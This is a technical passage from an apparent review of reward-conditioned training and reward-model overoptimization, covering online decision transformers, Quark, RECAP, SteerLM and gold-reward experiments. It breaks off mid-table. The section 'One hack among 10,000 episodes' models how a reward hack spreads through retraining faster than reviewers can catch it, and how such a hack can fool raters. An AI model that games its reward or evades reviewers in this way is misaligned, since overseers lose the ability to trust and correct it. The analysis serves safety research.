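The online decision transformer gets past this limit by adding the agent's own attempts to the data. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, first trained an agent on a fixed dataset and put the best episodes from that dataset in a buffer. They then repeated four steps:

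1. The agent attempts the task with a high requested score.
2. The training program records the score that the agent actually earned.
3. The new episode replaces the oldest one in the buffer, with the earned score as its label.
4. The agent trains on the buffer for 300 updates.

For example, a simulated one-legged robot was given a target of 7,200 points, twice an expert's score. If it earned 3,000, the episode was relabelled as an example of how to earn 3,000. Without this relabelling, the agent soon stopped improving. The training also sets a minimum average randomness for the agent's actions, so that new attempts differ from old ones.

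Online training raised the robot's normalised score from 67 to 98 in one test, but made almost no difference for a simulated cheetah. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) reports that the method struggles when the initial data are poor, and that requesting a score far from what the agent can expect makes this worse. The paper's remedy is to add gradients from TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which brings back the direct optimization that advocates of conditioning hoped to avoid.

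Quark applies a similar loop to text. In each round, it generates new continuations conditioned on the top reward token. Lu and colleagues sort old and new texts together before each retraining, so a text in the top fifth can drop to a lower bin as better-scoring texts are added. Toxicity fell in every bin from round to round, so the top token represented less toxic text each time.

Much of Quark's effect comes from repeatedly sampling new text and training on it. When the original model generated all the new text, 18% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, compared with 3.5% when the model being trained generated it, conditioned on the top reward token. Running more rounds with the same number of training updates also lowered toxicity. Lu and colleagues measured toxicity with the same scorer used in training, so these figures show stronger optimization but not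 necessarily better text.

### How the cap multiplies

One exact selection of the top fraction q gives each surviving output a probability of γ(x)/q, where γ is the base distribution. Suppose the developer then samples from the resulting model and again keeps the top fraction q. The survivors make up a fraction q² of the original distribution, and each has probability γ(x)/q². After k rounds,

Q_k(x) = γ(x)/qᵏ

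for outputs in the top qᵏ of the base distribution, and zero for the rest. So k exact rounds at q are the same as one selection at qᵏ. Three rounds at 10% raise the cap from 10 to 1,000 and the KL divergence from 2.3 nats to 6.9.

In the earlier example, 0.1% of the base model's outputs are exploits with very high scores. Average true value is 1.69 after one round of conditioning on the top 10% of scores and 1.93 after two. After three rounds, every output is an exploit and the average is −5. The average collapses right after a round in which it rose, even though the developer never requests anything stricter than the top 10%.

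Repetition also reduces the number of draws needed for strict selection. Finding an output in the top millionth by drawing from the base model takes about a million draws. Six rounds that each keep the top 10% reach the same point with about ten draws per selected output in each round.

The cap grows more slowly in Quark because old text stays in the pool. Suppose each round adds as much text as the pool held at the start, and the top token covers the top fifth of the pool. With an exact fit, the cap after five rounds is 126. If new text replaced the old each round, the cap would be 5⁵, or 3,125.

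Quark's KL penalty adds little further restraint. It averages over the original model's next-token probabilities, so its effect is the same as mixing some of the original model's predictions into the training data. If d is a token's frequency at some point in the top-bin texts and p₀ is its probability under the original model, the best fit is

(d + βp₀)/(1 + β).

At Lu and colleagues' default of β = 0.05, the original model gets a weight of just under 5%. Removing the penalty hardly changed the toxicity scores.

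All these caps apply only to outputs the base distribution can produce. An online agent can also find new behaviour through random actions and imperfect imitation. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* says that an agent that imitates people more accurately should be safer but will explore less.

### One hack among 10,000 episodes

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks argued that new behaviour would take many rounds to become common, which would give people time to intervene. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent trained this way learns a model of its environment, and that a single experience can change that model. For example, when experimenters move the food in a maze, an animal that plans its route can head for the new location after finding it once, while an animal that relies on habit keeps returning to the old one.

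Marks replied with the example of an agent that has 10,000 stored episodes and aims for the top 5% of rewards. By chance it discovers a hack, a way to earn reward without doing the intended task, and the hack earns more than any previous episode. If the agent now hacked whenever it was asked for a top-5% reward, it would predict the other 499 of the top 500 episodes very badly. Training should therefore increase the hack's probability only slightly.

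The critic answered that one extreme reward can change the agent's idea of what rewards are possible. Suppose past rewards follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the 95th percentile is about 125. If one episode then earns 10,000, a sensible learner would conclude that the bell curve was wrong and that the true 95th percentile might be much closer to 10,000. In the critic's view, the agent would switch to hacking at once, because it has no list of past episodes to consult.

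Marks responded that the online decision transformer does keep such a list in its buffer, and that the developer would calculate the target reward from it instead of leaving the agent to guess. He added that the agent learns to imitate past episodes that earned the requested reward, not to maximize the probability of earning it.

Marks is right about the design he described, because one reward of 10,000 raises the average of 10,000 episodes by about a point but barely moves the 95th percentile. The critic's worry is more serious for other designs. Marks's recipe for sampling the exponential tilt relies on the model's estimate of how common each reward is, which one outlier could distort. Zheng and colleagues found that a fixed target of twice the expert's score worked better than percentile targets. With such a target, an exact learner would immediately copy a hack if it were the only episode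 to earn the requested score.

Marks's prediction argument is also weaker against small errors than against a complete switch. An agent that hacks 10% of the time, when the rate in the data is 0.2%, increases its average loss by only 0.1 nats per top episode.

To see how fast the hack spreads, suppose the agent fits the top 500 episodes exactly, 10,000 new episodes replace the buffer each round, and hacks always rank highest. After the first retraining, the agent hacks in one episode out of 500, or 0.2%. The next buffer contains 20 hacks, which make up 4% of the top 500. The one after that contains 400, or 80%. The following buffer contains 8,000, enough to fill all 500 places.

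This calculation supports Marks's claim that the change isn't immediate, but people would still have little time to react. A reviewer who reads 100 random episodes per round has an 18% chance of seeing a hack when 0.2% of episodes contain one, and a 98% chance when 4% do. The next retraining takes the share to 80%. A reviewer who read the 100 highest-scoring episodes instead would notice the hack as soon as it appeared, if they could recognise it. If an imperfect fit raised the share to 10% at the first retraining, the second would raise it to 100%.

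### Ways to slow or stop the spread

The table shows the share of the agent's episodes that are hacks after each retraining, for this case and four alternatives, under the same assumptions about fit and ranking.

| Training data and target | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New episodes replace the buffer | 0.2% | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| The buffer keeps every episode | 0.2% | 2.1% | 15% | 89% | 100% |
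| Half the buffer is always human | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Half the top 500 are always human | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| The score threshold never changes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Marks suggested the simple idea of drawing a fixed proportion of the training data, such as 50%, from the original human episodes. At 50%, hacks multiply by ten each round instead of 20, but they still fill the top 500 by the fourth retraining because they outrank the human episodes. If a fraction h of the buffer is human, each round multiplies the hacked share by (1 − h)/q. For a top-5% target (q = 0.05), the share stops growing only when at least 95% of the buffer is human. Reserving half of the top 500 places for human episodes works better because hacks can then never exceed 50%, but half of what the agent imitates never improves.

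Suppose the developer uses the same target in every round, a score above the original 95th percentile. After one exact retraining, every output meets the target, so later rounds exclude nothing and the cap stays at 20. The average proxy reward also stops rising. A developer who wants a higher average can raise the threshold in steps, up to a limit chosen from the original data. If that limit is the original top 1%, the cap ends at 100 however many rounds it takes.

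Marks compared an agent with a fixed target to a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough result. However, he was most excited about a percentile target that rises with the agent's rewards, and the effect of that target compounds over repeated rounds of training. A fixed target protects against this compounding only if the agent can reach it. Zheng and colleagues' target of twice an expert's score provides no such protection because it always calls for more improvement.

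Marks also proposed updating the reward model with new human ratings during training, so that people could mark down the first attempts at deception before they became normal. Once the reward model ranks hacks at the bottom, the same selection of top-scoring episodes removes them. Even if 80% of the buffer is hacks, the other 20% can fill the top 500. If the whole buffer is hacks, the developer needs older episodes to recover, which is a good reason to keep them. New ratings help only if raters notice the hack, and if it fools them, their ratings will reinforce it.

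### Repeated advantage conditioning in robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses repeated conditioning in a method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied it to a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Each round works as follows:

1. Robots attempt a task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Human operators sometimes take over to correct mistakes.
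2. A value function, trained on all the data so far, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The value function gives each action an advantage, which measures how much better things went afterwards than it had predicted. Actions above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The robot model trains on all the data with these labels. At use, it receives the positive label.

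The threshold was usually set so that about 40% of the robots' own data counted as positive, a mild condition that gives a cap of 2.5 on each labelled action. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robots were reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues tightened the threshold so that only about 10% counted. These caps apply to single actions, so they multiply over an attempt, just as the caps for sentence labels multiply over a long reply.

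RECAP keeps all its old data, which slows compounding between rounds. Amin and colleagues also restart training from the original pretrained model each time, because they found that this helped avoid drift. Restarting should prevent fitting errors from building up in the weights, but it doesn't undo the selection, because the latest robot model collected the new data.

After two rounds of training, robots folded 50% more T-shirts and shorts per hour and assembled boxes twice as fast. In a stricter test that required a T-shirt's collar to face up, the final model succeeded 97% of the time. RECAP also completed far more laundry per hour than PPO trained on the same data. That comparison does not show which method exploits a reward more, because PPO normally learns from fresh attempts but here had to learn from stored ones.

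Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, with people judging success. This gives some protection against errors in the value function, because a robot that scored well on the value function but failed the task would have lowered the success rate. But human judgements also supplied the training reward, so the results cannot reveal behaviour that people wrongly judge to be successful. The results also cover only two rounds, so they don't show what would happen after ten.

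RECAP can strengthen the positive label's effect when the model is used by exaggerating the difference between the model's behaviour with and without the label. At high settings, the team did see one sign of too much optimization, as movements shifted towards the edge of what the model had learned and could become too aggressive. The team therefore relied mainly on the threshold.

*Physical AI* (2026) describes the same cycle of collecting data in batches and retraining with advantage labels, and notes that it allows independent validation on the robot between updates. It also warns that policies may exploit errors in learned simulators to inflate their estimated returns. In RECAP, a direct test would compare the value function's predictions with success labels from new judges after each round. A widening gap would be evidence of overoptimization.

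## Evidence from comparisons against a gold reward

The arguments so far rest mostly on perfect learners and invented errors. To measure how much real conditioned models exploit real reward models, researchers must score the same outputs with both the proxy and a gold reward. Two experiments each used one reward model to train both conditioned models and PPO models, and outside judges rated the conditioned models about as highly as the PPO models. Neither experiment's results include the reward model's scores for those outputs, so they show that conditioning can compete with PPO, but not that it exploits the reward model less.

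### The experiment that would settle it

In a footnote, Gao and colleagues suggested a basic test of reward conditioning, which involves conditioning a decision transformer on a range of proxy scores and measuring the gold score that each one produces.

1. A gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model learns from the labels.
2. The proxy scores a large set of responses from one base model, and the experimenters train the conditioned model on these scored responses.
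3. They train the same base model with PPO against the same proxy, using several strengths of KL penalty, and save copies along the way.
4. They ask the conditioned model for a range of scores, from ordinary ones to ones that no training example reached.
5. Both models answer new prompts, and the experimenters plot average gold reward against average proxy reward at every setting.

The plot should use the proxy score the answers received, because a conditioned model may miss the requested score. Suppose a request for 3 produces answers with an average proxy score of 1.8 and an average gold score of 1.2. The model fell 1.2 points short of the request, which is a failure of imitation. The reward model overrated the answers by only 0.6 points.

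A small gap between proxy and gold reward can also mean that a method barely optimized. Suppose the conditioned model's answers average 1.0 on the proxy and 0.8 on gold, while PPO's average 2.0 and 1.2. PPO's gap is four times as large, but its answers score higher on gold. It is more useful to compare the conditioned model with an earlier PPO checkpoint that also scored 1.0 on the proxy. If that checkpoint scored 0.8 on gold, the two methods exploit the reward model equally, and conditioning stopped sooner. If it scored 0.5, conditioning produced more real improvement for the same proxy gain.

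### Why equal KL is a poor yardstick

Changes in style alone can raise KL considerably. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, noticed that their PPO model's responses always contained phrases like "Here is" or "Here are some". If a base model opened 5% of its replies this way and a trained model always did, with no other change, the KL would be 3.0 nats, about the same as from picking the best of 53 replies.

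Conditioned models can also drift from the starting model for reasons unrelated to exploiting the reward model, especially if they learn from text that the base model didn't write. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM, a conditioning method for chat models, moved far from the starting model and reached a very large perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned its text very low probability. A second conditioning method in the paper, which uses feedback written in words, stayed close to the starting model. A comparison at equal KL would penalize the SteerLM version for all of its drift, whatever the cause.

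Gao and colleagues found that under PPO without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Best-of-n adds only about log n. Comparing methods at equal proxy reward is better than comparing them at equal KL, because both methods are meant to raise the proxy reward. However, two methods can reach the same average proxy reward with very different numbers of extreme scores, so a good experiment would also record how often each method produces outputs with extreme scores, and the gold reward of those outputs.

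### Gold-reward curves for best-of-n and PPO

Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n in this way, but did not test reward conditioning. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then shifted all scores so that the starting model's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

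Gold reward first rose and later fell under both methods. With d = √KL, these curves fit the results:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- PPO: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs the early gain and β governs the later loss. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

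In a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, PPO initially needed a larger proxy gain than best-of-n for the same gold reward, but PPO's gold reward peaked higher. The early gap therefore didn't predict which method would reach the higher peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimizing against them did less damage. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

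A KL penalty did not reduce exploitation in these experiments. At a given KL, it raised PPO's proxy reward without measurably raising gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, but it means that a strong penalty does not automatically make PPO a harder baseline for conditioning to beat.

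They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as unusually long answers. If they are right, this supports the advice to request ordinary scores.

Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh ratings. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, their formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the stages' distances sum to d.

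The gold model in these experiments also makes mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets in water, and the gold model scored it 0.55. The extra selection raised the gold score but replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out this kind of error. They also note that reward models may be correlated with one another. If so, a synthetic gold score would miss some of the exploitation that people would see.

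Removing reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent overoptimization. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure and found that these methods also overoptimize. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. Direct alignment still pushes the model towards preferred responses and away from rejected ones, whereas reward conditioning only predicts labelled text. These results therefore weaken the argument from offline training more than the argument from imitation.

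### Best-of-n as conditioning on a random threshold

Best-of-n requires no training of the language model, so researchers can test it over a very wide range of settings. Its results also apply quite directly to an ideal conditioned model. Suppose a model writes n replies to a prompt. Given the second-highest score, the highest-scoring reply is a random draw from all the replies the model could have written that score above it. Best-of-n is therefore the same as conditioning on a score above a threshold, except that the threshold is the second-highest score, which varies randomly from one set of replies to the next. On average, a share 2/(n + 1) of the base model's outputs scores above the threshold, which is the top fifth at n = 9, the top 5% at n = 39 and the top 0.2% at n = 1,000.

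The gold reward of best-of-n is then an average of the gold rewards that ideal conditioning would earn at many thresholds. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so some fixed threshold does at least as well as best-of-n at its best setting. Ideal conditioning also overoptimizes if best-of-n does. At n = 60,000, almost every threshold in the average keeps less than 0.02% of outputs. If the gold reward of best-of-n has fallen by that point, ideal conditioning must also have lost gold reward at some threshold that strict.

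The exponential tilt is also a mixture of thresholds, because it always gives more weight to outputs with higher scores. For any single prompt, the best threshold therefore yields at least as much gold reward as the best tilt. This favours conditioning over KL-penalised RLHF only in principle, because a developer would need gold scores to find the best threshold and the argument assumes a perfect learner.

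Trained models differ from this ideal in ways that best-of-n cannot capture. Best-of-n scores every draft with the reward model, whereas a conditioned model relies on what it learned in training about high-scoring text. Best-of-n also compares replies to the same prompt, while the labels used for conditioning often rank replies across the whole dataset. For both reasons, a conditioned model will usually optimize less strongly than best-of-n. It can also introduce errors when conditioned on a score beyond those in its training data.

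### How preference data limits every method

Aouad and colleagues published a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment in 2026. For their preference data, the gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons covering 1,000 prompts. For testing, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They measured best-of-n by selecting from these responses and the exponential tilt by reweighting them. They did not train a language model against the proxy.

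For both methods, the highest gold reward at any setting grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so extra data brings quickly diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99% of the variation under both best-of-n and the tilt, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The pattern held a little less closely when added noise changed a third of the labels.

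Their theory gives a limit that conditioning cannot escape either. It treats gold rewards as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any method that chooses responses using M comparisons, within a KL budget of K, gains at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Ideal conditioning on the top tenth has a KL of 2.3 nats, so its gold reward can rise by at most 2.15σ. With a perfect reward model, it would rise by 1.75σ.

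For setting the threshold, Aouad and colleagues' theory recommends increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM). Ideal conditioning has a KL of ln(1/q), so this corresponds to keeping the top-scoring share q of responses, with q roughly 1/(pM). If one response in 1,000 suits a given prompt (p) and the reward model learned from 100,000 comparisons (M), that is about the top 1%. The recommendation covers only how fast the budget should grow, so the exact percentage could easily be several times larger or smaller. Still, a developer with little preference data should request more modest scores.

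The same pool of responses could show how an ideal conditioned model would perform. For each prompt, one would average the gold scores of the top 10% of responses by proxy score, then repeat this with stricter thresholds. Even the top 0.1% would leave about eight responses per prompt. This would separate the reward model's errors from those a conditioned model makes in learning, without having to train a conditioned model.

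Aouad and colleagues list Huang and colleagues' 2025 analysis of best-of-n among the works on reducing overoptimization with pessimistic scores or several reward models. A developer could also use such scores as labels for reward conditioning, so a benefit from better scoring would not by itself favour best-of-n or PPO over reward conditioning.

### Conditioning and PPO with the same reward model

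Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained 8-billion-parameter models with both reward conditioning and PPO. They trained a reward model on two public datasets of human preferences and used it to score about 100,000 existing responses. The conditioned model learned to predict each response from its prompt and score. PPO used the same prompts and reward model, with a KL penalty of 0.01.

Hu and colleagues scaled the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and most fell between −2.5 and 2.5. But they asked the conditioned model for a score of 5.0 throughout the evaluation, and the theory predicts problems with requests this extreme.

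Human judges and GPT-4 assessed the responses to 160 prompts. The table gives GPT-4's average scores out of ten.

| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 |
| Reward-weighted training | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 |
| Reward conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 |

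The human judges also ranked conditioning and PPO about equal. Conditioning took 65 GPU hours, compared with 730 for PPO.

Both sets of judges were separate from the reward model, so their ratings are much better evidence than the training reward. (Korbak and colleagues scored outputs with the training reward itself.) But the judges could easily make the same errors as the reward model. The human judges looked at content, clarity and friendliness, and deliberately ignored truthfulness. GPT-4's instructions listed helpfulness, relevance and detail, but not accuracy. One prompt asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, and requested step-by-step reasoning. The conditioned model answered 200 million, attributed the figure to a telecommunications report, and then discussed the growth of the mobile industry without deriving the number. GPT-4 praised the answer's thoroughness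 and gave it nine out of ten, compared with seven for PPO's. If the reward model also overrates confident detail, a model that learned to exploit this would appear to improve on this test.

The lead of 0.04 points in GPT-4's average score is too small to mean much. GPT-4 scored all five answers in a single prompt, and the printed template always puts the conditioned model's answer first. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, but Hu and colleagues do not report repeating the evaluation with the answers rearranged.

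The results for the other two methods show why filtered fine-tuning is a poor substitute for conditioning in such comparisons. Filtering kept every response with a score above zero, which is far less selective than requesting a score of 5.0. GPT-4 rated the filtered model below the starting model, although the human judges ranked it higher. Reward-weighted training, a supervised version of the exponential tilt, weights each example in proportion to exp(score/5). A response that scores 2.5 therefore counts only 2.7 times as much as one that scores −2.5, so the model still learns a lot from bad responses. The conditioned model also trained on the bad responses, but because they were labeled with their scores, it could learn not to reproduce them when asked for a high score.

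Asking for a score of 5.0 did not ruin the responses, which gives some reassurance about requesting high scores, but the experiment cannot show whether the model achieved anything close to 5.0. At equal quality, a lower average proxy score than PPO's would suggest that conditioning exploited the reward model less than PPO did, and a higher one would suggest that it exploited the reward model more.

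### SteerLM and PPO

SteerLM (Dong and colleagues, 2023) conditions on several ratings at once. One model learns to predict human ratings of qualities such as correctness and coherence, then labels a set of conversations with its predictions. The language model trains on the labelled conversations, and users request the ratings they want. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way. They usually requested zero for creativity, humour and toxicity, and the top rating of 4 for every other quality.

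GPT-4, which was independent of the training reward, scored the model 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions. This was then the highest score for an open model trained without data from a more powerful model. The team also trained an RLHF model for comparison, but the two models used different scorers, so a difference in quality could come from the scorer rather than the method.

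Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, removed that difference by using one reward model, with 70 billion parameters, for several methods. They built all the models on Llama 3 70B and introduced SteerLM 2.0, which repeats two steps:

1. The current conditioned model writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts.
2. The reward model's ratings determine how much weight each response should have, and the model trains to match those weights.

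The target probability of a response is proportional to its probability under an ordinary fine-tuned model times the probability that it would earn the requested ratings. That second factor never exceeds one, so the density ratio is capped, as it is under a threshold. The team requested the top rating for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but a middle rating of 2 for complexity and verbosity. They found this gave better responses than requesting the maximum on every scale.

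The table shows the main results. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 0.603 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 29.2 | 42.5 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 0.563 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0, one round | 8.24 | 31.1 | 38.8 | 0.591 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 0.591 |

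SteerLM 2.0 has the best score on MT-Bench, graded here by GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo was not the training reward, but the team also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep. Every method in the table was therefore partly optimized for MT-Bench, which makes it less trustworthy as a gold measure.

SteerLM 2.0 does not consistently beat PPO on the other tests. On Arena Hard, the difference is well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, PPO is ahead by 3.2 points, or about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. PPO does worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model recognises true answers. The team suspects that PPO's training prompts, which differed from SteerLM's, contained too few multiple-choice questions, so this drop may not come from exploiting the reward model.

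The amount of training also differed. PPO used at most 8,192 responses (64 steps of 128), while SteerLM 2.0 used 200,000 in each round, about 24 times as many. A longer PPO run might have improved further or started to overoptimize, and the reported scores don't show which.

SteerLM's results contain a possible sign of overoptimization. From the original version to the second round of SteerLM 2.0, its MT-Bench score rose from 8.17 to 8.28, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 31.1 to 29.9, three points below the fine-tuned model's score. The drop between versions is smaller than one standard error, so it may be chance. If it is real, the reward model's scores for the AlpacaEval responses would help explain it. If those scores rose between versions, that would mean conditioning had overoptimized. A fall would suggest that the optimization was weak or didn't generalize to those prompts.

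These comparisons are also becoming dated. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, name PPO and GRPO, a newer algorithm without PPO's separate value model, as the methods that dominate current training. Many current rewards come from checking a mathematical answer or running a program's tests, and the errors in such checks may differ greatly from those of a learned reward model. SteerLM-style labels are still used as a baseline, but sometimes for a different purpose. *Steerable by Design* (2026), for instance, includes them in a comparison of ways to steer a model towards chosen concepts, where the aim is to control content rather than to increase reward.

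## Evidence on the diversity of outputs

Advocates of reward conditioning predicted that it would keep outputs more varied than RLHF does. In one fairly direct comparison, Quark and PPO with a KL penalty produced almost equally varied outputs. Reward conditioning does keep much more variety than training on only the highest-scoring text, which critics have sometimes treated as equivalent.

### Ways to measure variety

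Suppose a model answers the question "Why are you late?" ten times, blaming a delayed train in different words each time. These answers will score higher on a measure of diversity based on wording than on one based on meaning.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How evenly a set of texts spreads over the vocabulary | Whether the texts differ from one another |
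| Distinct n-grams | The share of n-word sequences that are not repeats | Meaning, and the effect of length |
| Self-BLEU | Shared wording between texts (lower means more varied) | Different wordings of the same idea |
| Semantic distance | How far apart the meanings are, according to a second model | Differences that the second model overlooks |
| Logical diversity | How often texts contradict rather than imply each other | Differences of style or topic |

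Token entropy can be high even after total collapse. If a model always writes the same 50-word text, with no word repeated, the entropy of the words pooled across its outputs is still 3.9 nats. Self-BLEU would detect this collapse because it averages the overlap in wording over all pairs of texts. *Toward Diverse Precondition Generation* (2021) uses both Self-BLEU and Self-BLEURT, which compares meanings using a model trained on human ratings.

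It also matters whether the texts answer one prompt or many. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For any diversity measure D,

per-prompt diversity = the average of D over the 500 sets of 16 answers,

across-prompt diversity = D of the set made up of the first answer to each prompt.

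Mode collapse is mainly a loss of per-prompt diversity. A model that has memorised one answer for each prompt has no per-prompt diversity, but its across-prompt diversity can be high.

Variety in next-token predictions can also differ from variety in finished texts. Suppose a model chooses evenly among ten opening tokens, each of which determines the remaining 29. The model has ten equally likely replies, yet its average entropy per token is below 0.1 nats. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the two kinds of variety separately and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

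Short or incoherent texts can make a model look varied. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared several training methods on chat models with 7 billion parameters. PPO's replies had by far the highest share of distinct words, at 0.34, compared with 0.10 for RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method. But PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's about 61, and longer texts repeat more words. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies to the reference replies only 32% of the time, compared with 64% for RLOO's.

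*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. This can reverse which of two models ranks as more diverse. If a base model gives 16 different answers, of which three are good, and an RLHF model gives 16 good answers of six kinds, the RLHF model gives twice as many different good answers.

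### Conditional pretraining and entropy

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount that scaling research recommends for that size. For the tasks of avoiding toxic text and personal information, they used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection. For the task of following a code style guide, they used 1.5 million Python files. They compared ordinary next-token training with five objectives that use feedback. Besides conditional training and filtering, there were three others:

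- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of sentences above a threshold and lowers the probability of the tokens in sentences below it.
- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) gives each sentence a weight of exp(reward/β).
- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected reward.

When the models wrote without a prompt, conditional training cut the average toxicity score about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The table summarises the toxicity models. The experimenters fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, to measure its general ability.

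| Objective | Reduction in toxicity | Token entropy | Distinct words within a text | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | baseline | baseline | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | large | lower | close to baseline | 71.4 |
| Filtering | large | somewhat lower | fairly close to baseline | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | large | about the same | slightly lower | 68.8 |
| AWR | slight | about the same | slightly lower | 66.0 |
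| RWR | slight | about the same | slightly lower | 58.2 |

Entropy and distinct words followed the same pattern in the models trained to avoid personal information. Korbak and colleagues conclude that none of the objectives caused a significant collapse in entropy or much repetitive text.

Conditional training lost some entropy, while three other objectives lost almost none. This is unsurprising for RWR and AWR, which barely reduced toxicity. The reward was minus the probability that a sentence was toxic, and β was 1, so RWR gave a certainly toxic sentence 37% of the weight of a harmless one. A model trained with such similar weights will write much like one trained without weighting. Unlikelihood training is a harder case for advocates of conditioning, because it greatly reduced toxicity with almost no loss of entropy. However, it also damaged the model's general ability, and its texts were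 slightly more repetitive.

Some loss of entropy probably comes from doing the task itself. Names, addresses and phone numbers are among the most varied tokens on the web, so a model that stops writing them will have lower token entropy even if nothing else changes.

The samples also had no prompt beyond the "good" token, so the experiment measured variety across everything the model writes, rather than among its answers to one question. A model could do well on this measure and still give nearly the same answer every time someone asks for a joke.

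Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left those runs out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning, so they report no comparison with PPO. A weak reinforcement learning baseline would have been a poor test of diversity anyway.

A conditioned model that keeps most of the web's variety also learns the web's bad text, but associates it with a different label. Another language model searched for prompts that would make the model produce this text. After ten rounds, conditional training was still up to ten times better than ordinary training on toxicity and personal information, but responses were getting worse with each round. The most effective prompt for extracting personal information was a list of email addresses. It extracted more from the conditioned model (0.058 detected items per character) than any prompt did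 from the ordinary one (0.036).

### Quark compared with PPO

The pretraining experiments lack a comparison with PPO, but Lu and colleagues ran one. They used Quark and PPO to train GPT-2 Large to avoid toxic text, with the same toxicity scorer for both methods and a KL penalty for PPO. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each of 10,000 prompts. They measured perplexity with a larger model, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

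| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
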